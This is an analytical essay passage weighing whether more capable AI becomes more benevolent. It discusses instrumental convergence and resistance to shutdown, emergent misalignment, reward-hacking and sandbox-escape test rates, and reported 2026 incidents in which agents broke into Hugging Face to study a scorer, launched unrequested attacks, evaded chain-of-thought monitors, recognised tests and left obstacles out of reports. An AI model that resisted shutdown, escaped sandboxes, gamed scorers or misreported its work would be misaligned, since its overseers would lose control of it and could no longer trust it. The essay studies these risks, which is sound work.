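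Drexler accepts that self-preserving behaviour can arise in ways like this. He calls it "contingent agency" because it depends on design and training choices that developers can change, whereas an animal's whole makeup serves survival and reproduction.

Language models can also pick up human drives from their training text. Much of it was written by people who feared death and wanted promotion, and the models can reproduce that behaviour when the context prompts it. In the revised version of his essay, published by AI Prospects, Drexler replies that such learned patterns depend on context and are easier to modify than an animal's drives. He may be right, but the argument from ancestry is still weaker if a model can learn these drives without having evolved them.

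### Drives and tasks

In his 2026 essay, Boudry relies on a similar contrast between evolved drives and programmed goals. He argues that evolved drives persist in every context, so a hungry fox is hungry wherever it is. On programmed goals, he quotes the AI scholar Jerry Kaplan, who sees no reason why a superintelligent AI would do anything except wait for input.

Boudry applies the contrast to deception. A moth with false eyes on its wings does not know it is deceiving anyone, but its genes spread further when the false eyes fool birds. He argues that once a language model is in use, its future spread does not depend on whether it fools people. He thinks a model that misleads someone only appears to deceive, just as a chatbot that professes undying love only appears to be in love.

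The forecasters of the AI Futures Project, whom Boudry criticises, reply that engineers at the leading laboratories describe AI systems as having motivations because this helps them predict what the systems will do. For most practical purposes that is a good enough reason. A machine that tricks a pensioner out of her savings harms her just as much if it has nothing to gain. Whether a machine has something to gain might still matter for prediction, because a creature that benefits from lying has a reason to lie wherever it can get away with it, while a machine that imitates liars may lie only in situations that resemble its training data.

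### How a harmless goal leads to power

The main reply to all these writers is that a machine with no drive for power might still seek it if power helps it do something else. Omohundro (2008) used the example of a robot that only wants to play chess. He argued that without special precautions it would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. His later paper *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) gives some of the reasons. The robot needs computing power to choose its moves and could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors. Having copies in several places would make the loss of any one of them less serious.

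Stuart Russell gave the coffee version of the argument in a 2019 public exchange with LeCun and Zador, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. He described a small Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent collects rewards as it moves from state to state, partly by choice and partly by chance. The agent in his example is a robot that is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off before it reaches the coffee, and the robot has a button that switches off the human.

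Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and there is a 1 percent chance that the human switches the robot off. The robot's expected reward is 0.99 if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button. It therefore presses the button, though it does not hate the human and is not afraid of anything. The result is the same for any chance p above zero, because 1 − p is then less than 1.

Suppose instead that a machine's only goal is to prove a theorem, and each hour of searching has a 1 percent chance of success. If the owner switches the machine off after 24 hours, its chance of finding a proof is 1 − 0.99²⁴, or about 21 percent. If it runs for 240 hours, the chance is 1 − 0.99²⁴⁰, or about 91 percent. It could also reach 91 percent within 24 hours by searching on ten computers at once, as long as they do not repeat one another's work. So the machine has a reason to delay shutdown and to get more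 computers, or money to rent them. Like the paperclip machine, it also has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal.

None of this depends on what the theorem is about, which is why Bostrom expects a wide range of final goals to lead to the same means. He avoids calling these means "drives". Most people file tax returns because they get into trouble if they don't, but we wouldn't say they have a drive to do it. A machine could likewise protect itself without valuing its survival. The argument from ancestry gives good reason to doubt that a designed machine would want power for its own sake, but it doesn't show that the machine would have no use for power.

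The reasoning applies only to a machine that has information about the world beyond its task and acts on its goal. A real chess program, like the Go programs, has no information about anything beyond its board, so it doesn't resist shutdown. A language model could write an excellent plan for keeping a chess robot switched on but not act on it. Drexler accepts that arguments for instrumental convergence are correct given their conditions, but complains that many writers forget the conditions and apply the conclusion to anything sufficiently intelligent.

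### Safeguards and wrong objectives

LeCun replied to Russell that nobody would be stupid enough to build a robot whose only objective was coffee. If harming a human reduces the robot's reward by 10, pressing the button is worth 1 − 10 = −9, and the robot leaves the human alone. Zador added that attacking people is risky because they may retaliate. Even without that penalty, if retaliation gives the robot a 5 percent chance of failing, pressing the button is worth 0.95, which is less than the 0.99 for leaving the human alone.

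Both answers change Russell's starting numbers, and he never claimed that his result held for all numbers. Zador's answer is also less convincing for more capable machines, since a superintelligence might have little to fear from retaliation. LeCun's answer is better, but it works only if designers think of everything that matters and give it enough weight.

The two sides disagreed about how likely designers are to manage this, and both used Facebook as evidence. LeCun, who worked there, said the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. He took this as a sign that people can correct a bad objective once problems appear. Russell replied that Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people, which LeCun had said only very stupid designers would do. Facebook's engineers could change the objective because their software did nothing to stop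 them. A machine whose objective was to maximise clicks, and which understood the change, would have a reason to prevent it.

### What the theorems on power-seeking prove

The AI researcher Alexander Turner, who blogs as TurnTrout, often agrees with Russell in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, but warns that the exchange could confuse a newcomer. Turner and colleagues formalized the argument in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021).

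Suppose a machine must choose between shutting down and staying on, and staying on lets it reach any one of three lasting outcomes, A, B or C. Each possible goal gives the four outcomes, including shutdown, different values. Any four different values can be assigned in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the highest value goes to A, B or C. For three quarters of these goals, then, the best plan begins with staying on. If staying on led to 99 outcomes instead of three, the share would be 99 percent.

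Turner and colleagues prove that this pattern holds quite generally in Markov decision processes. Roughly, if one choice leaves open the same kinds of options as another, plus some more, then it is the better choice under most reward functions. They define an agent's "power" as how well it could do from its current position, averaged over many possible goals.

The theorems make the strong assumption that the agent follows the best possible plan in a finite world it knows completely. The results about shutdown apply most clearly to an agent that cares about the distant future. A follow-up by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli (2022) covers agents that choose imperfectly, if changing their settings can direct them toward many different goals. More importantly, "most" means most ways of assigning the values, and developers might deliberately pick one of the six arrangements in which shutdown has the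 highest value.

The theorems are also about keeping options open, which is much less than taking over the world. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow uses decision theory to ask what a rational agent would tend to choose if chance determined its desires. He finds that it would tend to preserve its desires and keep later choices open, but finds no similar tendency to preserve itself or gather resources. He concludes that this supports Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weakly at best. Given the mathematics, it is reasonable to expect some resistance to shutdown from a machine with an arbitrary long-term goal, but we cannot use it to determine how likely anyone is to build such a machine.

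### Short tasks and short-lived parts

Optimists can therefore accept the mathematics but deny that future AI will have long-term goals. LeCun pointed out that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no reason to protect itself, and you can turn it off. Drexler observes that a system trained to win a game is not trained to want to play often, or at all. The Slate Star Codex *Book Review* of his report *Reframing Superintelligence* imagines a superintelligent Google Translate that handles hundreds of languages and complicated puns but is still only a translation app.

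Short tasks make power less useful. If a robot has two minutes to fetch a coffee, breaking into a data centre would only delay it. But a bounded task can still be unsafe. Russell's robot, for example, presses its button before the coffee arrives. The task also needs a clear end, because a robot that must make as sure as possible that the coffee arrived can keep checking forever.

Drexler also doubts that there will be a single machine to worry about. A modern AI product may use dozens of models, each briefly, with no lasting entity behind them. He proposes organising very capable systems the way people organise large projects. Some models would draw up plans, others would criticise them, and people would choose among them. Other models would then carry out limited tasks, while still others checked the results.

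This would make a grab for power harder, mainly because people decide whether a plan is carried out. Splitting the work into short-lived parts helps less. A company can pursue the same aim for decades while its employees come and go, because the aim is written down and each new employee takes it up. Bostrom makes the related point that, for software agents that can copy themselves and swap memories, survival may mostly mean that the goal continues, whichever copy pursues it.

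Drexler thinks the burden of proof favours him, because pessimists must show that every sufficiently capable AI would be dangerous, while he must show only that some designs would stay under control. The burden does favour him on whether safe superintelligence is possible. But one developer who builds a persistent agent with a bad goal could be enough to endanger people, even if everyone else uses Drexler's design.

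### Agents that work for hours or days

A commenter on Boudry's essay objected that it describes chatbots, which AI companies have already moved beyond. The commenter wrote that agents now pursue goals for about an hour and that this length doubles roughly every seven months, so agents with a fairly coherent identity and lasting goals will probably arrive soon. Those figures are too cautious, since METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days and the longest tasks are now well beyond an hour. But METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human, and an agent can finish a long task without wanting anything afterward.

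*Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, a post by Nate Soares, argues that the two are nevertheless connected. Someone who has to get a house built will run into a late delivery, a sick electrician and a flooded cellar, and the house gets finished only if they keep finding ways around such problems. A machine that reliably does this behaves as if it wants the house, whatever is or isn't going on inside it. Soares agrees that language models show no preferences that stay coherent over time unless a prompt or scaffold tries to give them some. (A scaffold is the software around a model that supplies it with instructions, tools and notes.)

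Agents that work for hours usually run in a scaffold of this kind. Someone sets an objective, and the software calls the model repeatedly, each time with a record of the work so far, until the task is finished. Each call may be as passive as Kaplan says. A model could answer the question "which action would best serve the goal now?" every few seconds without wanting anything. But if the software carries out every answer, the model and the software together will pursue the goal and work around obstacles.

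The agents of 2025 and 2026 only partly fit the optimists' description. They do not start work on their own initiative, and there is little reason to think they fear death as animals do. But during a task they can act on a goal over many steps, which is the condition that Drexler says careless writers leave out. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were working on an evaluation people had given them, and they needed no urge to dominate anyone to break in. Longer tasks will also make power more useful. Ten extra computers are worthless to an agent with a two-minute task, but could be very valuable to one with a month to prove a theorem.

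### Who directs a machine without drives

Suppose the optimists are right and developers build a superintelligence with no drives or lasting goals. It would not try to rule people or help them. It would not look for a cure for cancer unless someone asked it to. Human kindness, like greed, is a product of evolution, since parents who cared for their young left more descendants than parents who did not. Anyone who expects a machine to lack greed because it did not evolve should expect it to lack kindness for the same reason.

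Once somebody gave the machine an order, its aims would be that person's aims, which could do harm even if they seemed harmless. Drexler worries most about systems that people select because the systems please them. His example is social media, where software that kept users engaged also left many of them addicted and divided.

Some people would also give an obedient machine terrible orders. Zador and LeCun accept that armies of superintelligent robots might fight a third world war, but insist that the robots would "remain under our command, and we will have only ourselves to blame". The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who moderated the debate with Russell, was less comfortable with this and asked how anyone could guarantee that no single person would release dangerous AI out of greed for power. Pinker thought a would-be mass murderer was unlikely to succeed, because he would have to be a brilliant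 inventor and recruit perfectly loyal, competent and secretive accomplices. But an obedient superintelligence could do the inventing for him, and he would not need the accomplices.

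## Do more capable AI systems behave better?

If the benevolence claim is right, becoming more intelligent should make a machine treat people better. Today's AI systems are not superintelligent, but they vary widely in ability, so researchers can look for early signs of this trend.

Developers train chatbots to be polite and to refuse requests such as helping a poisoner. People rate a chatbot's answers, and training makes it more likely to give the kinds of answer they liked. Its good behavior is therefore not evidence that AI systems behave better as they become more capable.

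In the ideal experiment, researchers would train a series of models on the same material by the same method, without teaching any of them to behave well, so that the models differed only in ability. They would then watch what each model did when it could gain something by harming people. Commercial developers usually revise a model's safety training when they make it more capable, so a comparison of this year's model with last year's can't separate the effects of the two changes. Some studies get closer to the ideal by varying how long one model thinks or by comparing models of different sizes.

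### Does more reasoning make models more generous?

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had models play games that economists use to study cooperation. In one, the public goods game, four players start with 100 points each and either keep them or put them into a common pot. The pot doubles, and the players share it equally. If everyone contributes, everyone ends with 200 points. But a player who contributes 100 gets only 50 back from that contribution, so a player who keeps the 100 while the other three contribute ends with 250.

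GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without built-in reasoning, contributed in 96 of 100 trials. The researchers then made the same model write out its reasoning before it chose. With five or six steps of reasoning, it cooperated about 60 percent less often, and with fifteen steps it cooperated only a third of the time. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and then answer again had a similar effect. This comes close to the ideal experiment, because the training stayed the same and only the amount of reasoning changed.

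The researchers also compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same four companies. The table gives the number of cooperative choices in 100 trials, first without reasoning and then with it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the other game in the table, two players each choose whether to keep 100 points or give the other player 200.

| Company and models | Public goods game | Prisoner's dilemma |
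|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4o, o1 | 96, 20 | 95, 16 |
| Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 100, 2 | 96, 3 |
| DeepSeek: V3, R1 | 23, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Anthropic: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 99, 93 | 100, 96 |

Cooperation fell in every pair, contrary to what Singer's escalator of reason would lead us to expect. o1 was also less willing than GPT-4o to give up points to punish a player who had taken points from someone else (59 trials against 98), though DeepSeek's and Anthropic's reasoning models sometimes punished more. Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of four o1 players earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 did better than its partners by free-riding on their contributions, but GPT-4o contributed less as the rounds went on, and everyone ended with fewer points than in a group without o1.

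This evidence doesn't justify calling o1 greedy. No one is harmed when a model keeps its points, and the model may treat the question as a maths problem in which the highest score is the right answer. In one GPT-4o trial, the last reasoning step the model listed was to ensure its self-interest. Li and Shirado stress that reasoning need not have this effect, and that models can suggest cooperative choices when the instructions mention social preferences.

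The most useful result for the benevolence claim is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking, stayed almost as cooperative when it thought for longer. The same comparison within GPT-4o showed a larger drop in cooperation. So thinking longer doesn't make every model kinder or every model more selfish, and its effect seems to depend on the model's existing tendencies.

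### What larger models prefer

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked whether models have consistent values, and what those values are. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They repeatedly gave 23 models pairs of these descriptions, in both orders, and made them choose the one they would prefer.

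From the choices they estimated how much each model valued each outcome. Their method gives every outcome an average value μ and a variance σ², because models do not always answer the same way. The probability that a model prefers x to y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If the average values differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 percent of the time. If no set of values predicts the choices well, the model's preferences are a jumble.

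Such values fitted the choices of more capable models more closely. The largest models had circular preferences, preferring x to y, y to z and z to x, in less than 1 percent of the triples that the researchers sampled. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, these models named their most valued option more than 60 percent of the time.

More consistent values are not necessarily better, and the results on this were mixed. More capable models were more strongly opposed to gaining power by force, as believers in the benevolence claim would predict. Their moderate liking for other kinds of power did not change with scale. They were also more opposed to having their values changed in future, a preference Bostrom and Omohundro would expect of an agent with goals. Mazeika and colleagues note that this does not mean the models actively resist such changes.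 All these results are based on the models' stated preferences rather than their behavior.

The values of different models also became more alike as the models became more capable. The models learned from much the same text, and the researchers think this is probably why their values converged. If so, the convergence gives little support to the idea that intelligent minds discover the same moral truths. Some of the values are also unlikely to be moral truths. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American ones, and its own wellbeing more than that of a middle-class American. A forced choice between A and B may exaggerate such preferences, because it doesn't let a model decline to weigh one life against another.

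### Changing conduct without changing ability

Another way to test the link between intelligence and values is to change a model's training while leaving its ability roughly the same. Jan Betley and colleagues did this in 2025 and found an effect they were not looking for. They gave models some extra training, called fine-tuning, on examples in which the user received code with undisclosed security flaws. Some of the models then gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, saying, for instance, that AI should rule over humans. The hostility did not appear in models trained on examples where the user had asked for flawed code for a security lesson.

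Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that it is broad but uneven, with a fine-tuned model much more misaligned on some questions than on others. They could partly predict which ones from the model's internal activity when it had only read the questions, before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also changed this activity in broadly similar ways for the training prompts and the test questions, which may be why narrow training had such wide effects.

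A model that behaves worse after training on some bad code still keeps its knowledge and its grasp of ethics. It can still explain why cruelty is wrong, for example. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that intelligence keeps a mind's values good. But if a little training in dishonesty can make a model worse in general, a little training in honesty might make it better in general, which would make a developer's work easier.

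### Hot messes and long tasks

Pessimists usually imagine a machine that pursues the wrong goal consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether models fail in this way or whether their failures are closer to random. They gave a model the same question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same from one attempt to the next, as when the model always picks the same wrong answer, and variance is the part that changes. The researchers call variance divided by total error the model's "error-incoherence", which runs from 0 for a model that always fails in the same way to 1 for a model whose failures have no pattern. Error-incoherence can rise while a model improves. For example, if bias² falls from 0.10 to 0.02 and variance falls from 0.30 to 0.18, total error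 halves from 0.40 to 0.20, but error-incoherence rises from 0.75 to 0.90.

The tests included science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. In all of them, failures became less consistent the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took. When asked one question about disconnection repeatedly, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time. In the Qwen3 family, which comes in several sizes with the same basic design, larger models' failures were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

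Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI systems may cause something like industrial accidents, and are less likely to pursue a bad goal steadily. This is somewhat reassuring, but it does not support the claim that a much smarter machine would be benevolent, because a system that does harm at random is not benevolent either. Random failures are also easier to remove than a consistent bias. The researchers found that combining several attempts made the errors less incoherent. A company that wants reliable agents has good reason to do something similar, which would leave any bias in place.

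The two studies measured different things, so this result does not necessarily contradict the finding that larger models have more consistent preferences. Choosing between two options takes one step, but a programming task can take dozens, and a small early difference can make two attempts turn out differently. A model can therefore have consistent preferences and still behave differently each time it attempts a long task.

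### Newer models score better

The best evidence for optimists comes from comparisons of successive commercial models. Anthropic built more than 1,800 test scenarios around a sandbox, a closed computing environment that is supposed to keep a model away from everything outside it. The company weakened the sandbox on purpose, and in most scenarios the model could finish its task only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share of scenarios in which each model used files or credentials from outside:

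| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Mythos 5.2 escaped less often than its predecessors even though it was better at hacking, so its better behavior was not due to a lack of ability. In another of Anthropic's tests, it rediscovered 89.6 percent of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3 percent for Opus 5.5.

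Evidence also comes from outside the big developers. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched a public tracker that includes a test for "reward hacking", in which a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without really doing the task. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8 percent of the time across 25 scenarios. The rate was 4.1 percent for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Some of the worst results came from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

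Some of the most capable models are near the top of this list, which could support the benevolence claim. However, OpenAI and Anthropic also work hard to stop their models from cheating, and the figures don't separate the effect of that work from the effect of the models' ability. A company that does well on one kind of safety also does not always do well on another. Two of Google's newest models were the best at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, but another Google model had the highest of these cheating rates. If intelligence produced good conduct, the different kinds of good conduct should improve together more than they do.

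### Fewer failures, more serious ones

A model can behave better and still be more dangerous if it fails less often but does more harm when it fails. *Section 4a* summarizes part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document in which the company describes the model's abilities, tests and risks. It quotes Anthropic as calling the model the best-aligned it had released "by a significant margin". In the same card, Anthropic warned that the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released.

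Anthropic's own ratings changed over the following months. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rated the alignment risk very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no new concerning properties. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the risk of catastrophic harm from very low to low. Anthropic attributed the increase to greater uncertainty, after it had disclosed incidents involving its models in cybersecurity tests. The rating stayed at low for Mythos 5.2 in November, even though its sandbox results were much better.

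These ratings are reasonable evidence that current models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They are weaker evidence about superintelligence, partly because they also reflect the safeguards around a model, such as monitoring. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, in which case a trend across five models would be little help in predicting the next one.

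### The incidents of 2026

Most of the bad news comes from agents working on long technical tasks. METR's investigation of the July break-in at Hugging Face found that the OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised. METR thought their main aim was to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. This behaviour is closer to Russell's coffee robot than to a hot mess, since hundreds of agents making unrelated mistakes would not have all attacked the same target.

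*GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested two models in a fully simulated computer network with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed an attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside its task, in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

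These figures count completed attacks, so they reflect both a model's willingness to attack and its skill. If Sol started as many attacks as Astra but failed at most of them, Astra was more skilled but no more willing to attack. That would still count against the benevolence claim, since the more capable model should hold back if the claim is true. It would also fit the warning about Mythos Preview, because the same tendency does more harm in a more skilful model.

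Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI withheld its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, from the public in late September because the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done. OpenAI also briefly paused training of its most capable systems and resumed it after cutting off their internet access. Earlier that month, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* announced six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour over the previous six months.

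GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, cheated least of the models in Gray Swan's test. OpenAI's own findings, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, are less favorable. The model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work.

We should be careful about inferring a trend from the incidents, because we have only counts of them and no rates. Developers now run far more agents and give them longer tasks and better tools, so the number of incidents could rise even if each agent became more trustworthy. Companies have also become more willing to report incidents. But the incidents do rule out the view that models this capable are already too intelligent to take serious unauthorised actions.

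### Models that suspect a test

Many of the favourable results come from tests, and capable models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model. According to Anthropic, this makes the models' real-world behaviour harder to predict.

Anthropic also examined the models' internal activity, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). An investigator with tools for reading this activity reviewed transcripts of each model's behaviour in an automated audit. A judge then scored whether the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. The judge found this in 43 percent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic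 did not say how much the models' behaviour changed as a result, or in which direction.

A rough calculation suggests that this rise alone cannot explain the better sandbox results. Suppose that a model never escapes when it suspects a test, and that the audit percentages also hold for the sandbox scenarios. Mythos 5.1 escaped in 21 percent of all scenarios, so it must have escaped in about 32 percent (0.21 / 0.65) of those in which it suspected nothing. If Mythos 5.2 were equally ready to escape but suspected a test 43 percent of the time, it would have escaped in about 18 percent of scenarios (0.32 × 0.57), but it escaped in only 3.1 percent. The second assumption is weak, because a sandbox with a convenient hole in it may look much more like a test than an ordinary conversation does. If Mythos 5.2 recognised nearly all the scenarios as tests, we can learn little from its good behaviour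 in them.

OpenAI has the same difficulty. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Mowshowitz expects later Astra models will always know when they are being tested unless OpenAI changes course. He also argues that when tests become more misleading, an unchanged score means developers are losing ground. He may be too pessimistic about the score, since the same tests can also become harder for a model that takes on more demanding work.

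Developers can avoid part of the problem by watching models at work. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes monitoring during training and internal use, simulations of ordinary use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour, along with fixed tests. In November the research organisation Transluce agreed to send staff into OpenAI for six weeks to find out how well the company's tests capture behaviour such as deception and reward hacking (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

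### Do models only continue a story?

Some people dismiss all this evidence, good and bad, because they think a language model only continues whatever story it is given. Models learned by predicting text, including many stories about computers that lie to their crews or refuse to be switched off. If a researcher sets up a scene like that, the model will continue the story. On this view, which resembles Boudry's point that chatbots only appear to deceive or fall in love, the experiments show what humans have written about machines, not what machines want.

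The objection explains emergent misalignment rather well. Code with a hidden flaw is the sort of thing a malicious character would write, so a model that learns to produce it may keep acting as that character when the subject changes. Writing flawed code at a teacher's request doesn't imply malice, which would explain why the hostility disappeared in that version of the experiment. Some questions also invite a malicious answer more than others, which fits the unevenness Zhang and colleagues describe.

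It also explains part of the cooperation results. A step-by-step analysis of a public goods game resembles one in an economics textbook, where the answer is to keep the money. To guard against this kind of problem, Li and Shirado did not tell the models that the game would last several rounds, in case the models reproduced the literature's finding that cooperation earns more in repeated games.

Mazeika and colleagues partly answer the story objection. If models merely repeated scraps of opinion, their preferences should contradict one another, and in large models they rarely do. But a model that played one consistent character would also have consistent preferences, so their answer only counts against random repetition.

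The objection explains the sandbox results less well. Successive Claude models faced the same kind of scene, so they should have behaved alike if the scene determined their behavior, but the rate fell from 39 percent to 3.1 percent across these models. The objection also doesn't easily explain why agents attacked Hugging Face to learn about a scorer. Rogue computers in films usually want to rule the world or save themselves, and few try to learn how they are scored. That interest makes more sense in systems that developers have trained by rewarding success. Hägele and colleagues point out that a language model does not start out pursuing goals and has to be trained to do so. After that training, it has learned which actions tend to succeed as well as which words tend to follow.

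It made no difference to Hugging Face whether the agents were pursuing a goal or playing a role, because they broke in either way. The distinction matters more for predicting when it will happen again, since a model that is playing a role may behave well once the scenario changes.

The objection also applies to good behaviour. If a hostile model is playing a character from its training text, so is a helpful one, and developers have worked hard to get models to play the helpful character. Anyone who dismisses the break-ins as fiction should also dismiss the courtesy, which would leave no behavioural evidence for the benevolence claim.

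## Would a superintelligence have reasons to keep and help humans?

A superintelligence that cared nothing for people might still look after them if they were useful, as a farmer might look after a cow for its milk. Some writers hope that human labour, trade, curiosity, the climate or fear of stronger machines elsewhere would give it a reason to do so. Each of these reasons depends on circumstances, and could disappear if they changed.

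A superintelligence could also have a reason to keep humans without having a reason to help them. A farmer keeps a cow fed and healthy, but also decides when it breeds and dies. A superintelligence that kept ten thousand people in a comfortable reserve would preserve the human species without helping the billions outside.

### Machines that need people

Today's AI systems depend completely on humans, who run the power stations, replace broken chips and mine copper for the cables. If an AI killed all these people, its data centres would soon stop working. An AI with any long-term goal therefore has a reason to keep them alive, even if the goal has nothing to do with humans.

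In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) studies how this dependence would end. He imagines an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning that computers can do all economically valuable work, including physical work through machines they control. He calls a kind of work a bottleneck if the economy cannot grow indefinitely without more and more of it, or if its value rises without limit. Likely examples are producing energy, delivering goods and maintaining infrastructure. Restrepo proves that if computing power keeps growing, computers eventually take part in all bottleneck work and do most of it. Humans may keep some other work, such as crafts and live performance, because the economy can grow without more of it.

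If half of us stopped working today, Restrepo writes, the economy would collapse, but in a world with AGI "we would not be missed". To see why, suppose machines bake bread and people drive the delivery vans. If the number of machines doubles every year and the number of drivers stays the same, the bakeries will soon make far more bread than the drivers can deliver, and the best use for another machine will be to drive a van. The same thing happens in every job that limits the output of the rest of the economy.

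His proof gives no date, and the change could be slow or sudden. If computing power is scarce, firms automate jobs gradually as computing power gets cheaper. But if it is plentiful and only the right algorithm is missing, a job can disappear as soon as somebody finds that algorithm. The last people who can do an essential task may be very well paid until a machine can do it.

A machine's dependence on humans doesn't protect everyone, even while it lasts. A machine that needs electricians has less reason to care about pensioners than about electricians. It also has a reason to end its dependence, because the workers it needs can stop it by refusing to work. It might treat people well until its robots could run the power station, so its good behaviour before then would be poor evidence of what it would do afterwards.

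### Trade with a machine that is better at everything

Humans might still have something to sell when robots can do every job. In the early nineteenth century, the economist David Ricardo showed that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Each should specialize in the work for which it gives up less other output than its partner would, which economists call its comparative advantage.

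Suppose that in one day a machine can write 100 programs or clean 20 solar panels, and Ana can write 1 program or clean 10 panels. The machine needs 10 clean panels a day. If it cleans them itself, it has time to write only 50 programs, but if Ana cleans them, it can write 100. The machine gains by hiring her for any wage below 50 programs a day, and she gains from any wage above 1, which is what she could write by herself. The machine cleans twice as fast as Ana, but it hires her because its time is worth more when it writes programs.

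Ana's wage cannot rise above 50 programs, because above that the machine would do better to clean the panels itself. Restrepo finds a similar ceiling for the whole economy, where in the long run nobody earns more than the value of the computing power needed to replace them.

This ceiling would make human wages a tiny share of total income. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations per second, and that all computers together might eventually perform 10⁵⁴. Eight billion brains at the higher figure perform 8 × 10²⁷, less than one part in 10²⁶ of that total. Even a tiny share of an enormous economy could be a good living if Ana could still afford food.

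### The field that feeds Ana

Ana's food grows in a field. Suppose somebody could cover the field with solar panels to power another machine. The new machine writes 100 programs a day, and its upkeep costs the equivalent of 20, so its owner can pay up to 80 a day in rent. Ana can pay 50 at most, so she loses the field and goes hungry, even though she still has a comparative advantage in cleaning and the first machine would still hire her.

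Ricardo's argument shows how two parties should divide the work if both are there to do it, but not whether the weaker party earns enough to stay alive.

Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay by Matthew Barnett, makes this argument for a whole economy with a standard formula for output:

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ

Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour (including AGIs that do human work), K is capital such as factories, and W is land. The exponents a, b and c are positive and add up to 1. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker. If labour and capital both grow n-fold while land and technology stay the same, the wage changes by a factor of n⁻ᶜ. With c = 0.1, a thousandfold expansion cuts the wage in half, and a millionfold expansion cuts it to a quarter of its original level.

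Better technology can more than make up for this, and Barnett thinks it plausibly will for many years. But he doubts that technology can improve forever. Growth of just 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In a world without AGI, wages cannot stay below subsistence for long, because workers starve and the survivors' labor becomes more valuable. If machines can do the same work on less energy than a human needs, wages could stay below subsistence.

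Barnett guesses there is a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. The formula shows how this could happen, but the probabilities are his own judgment.

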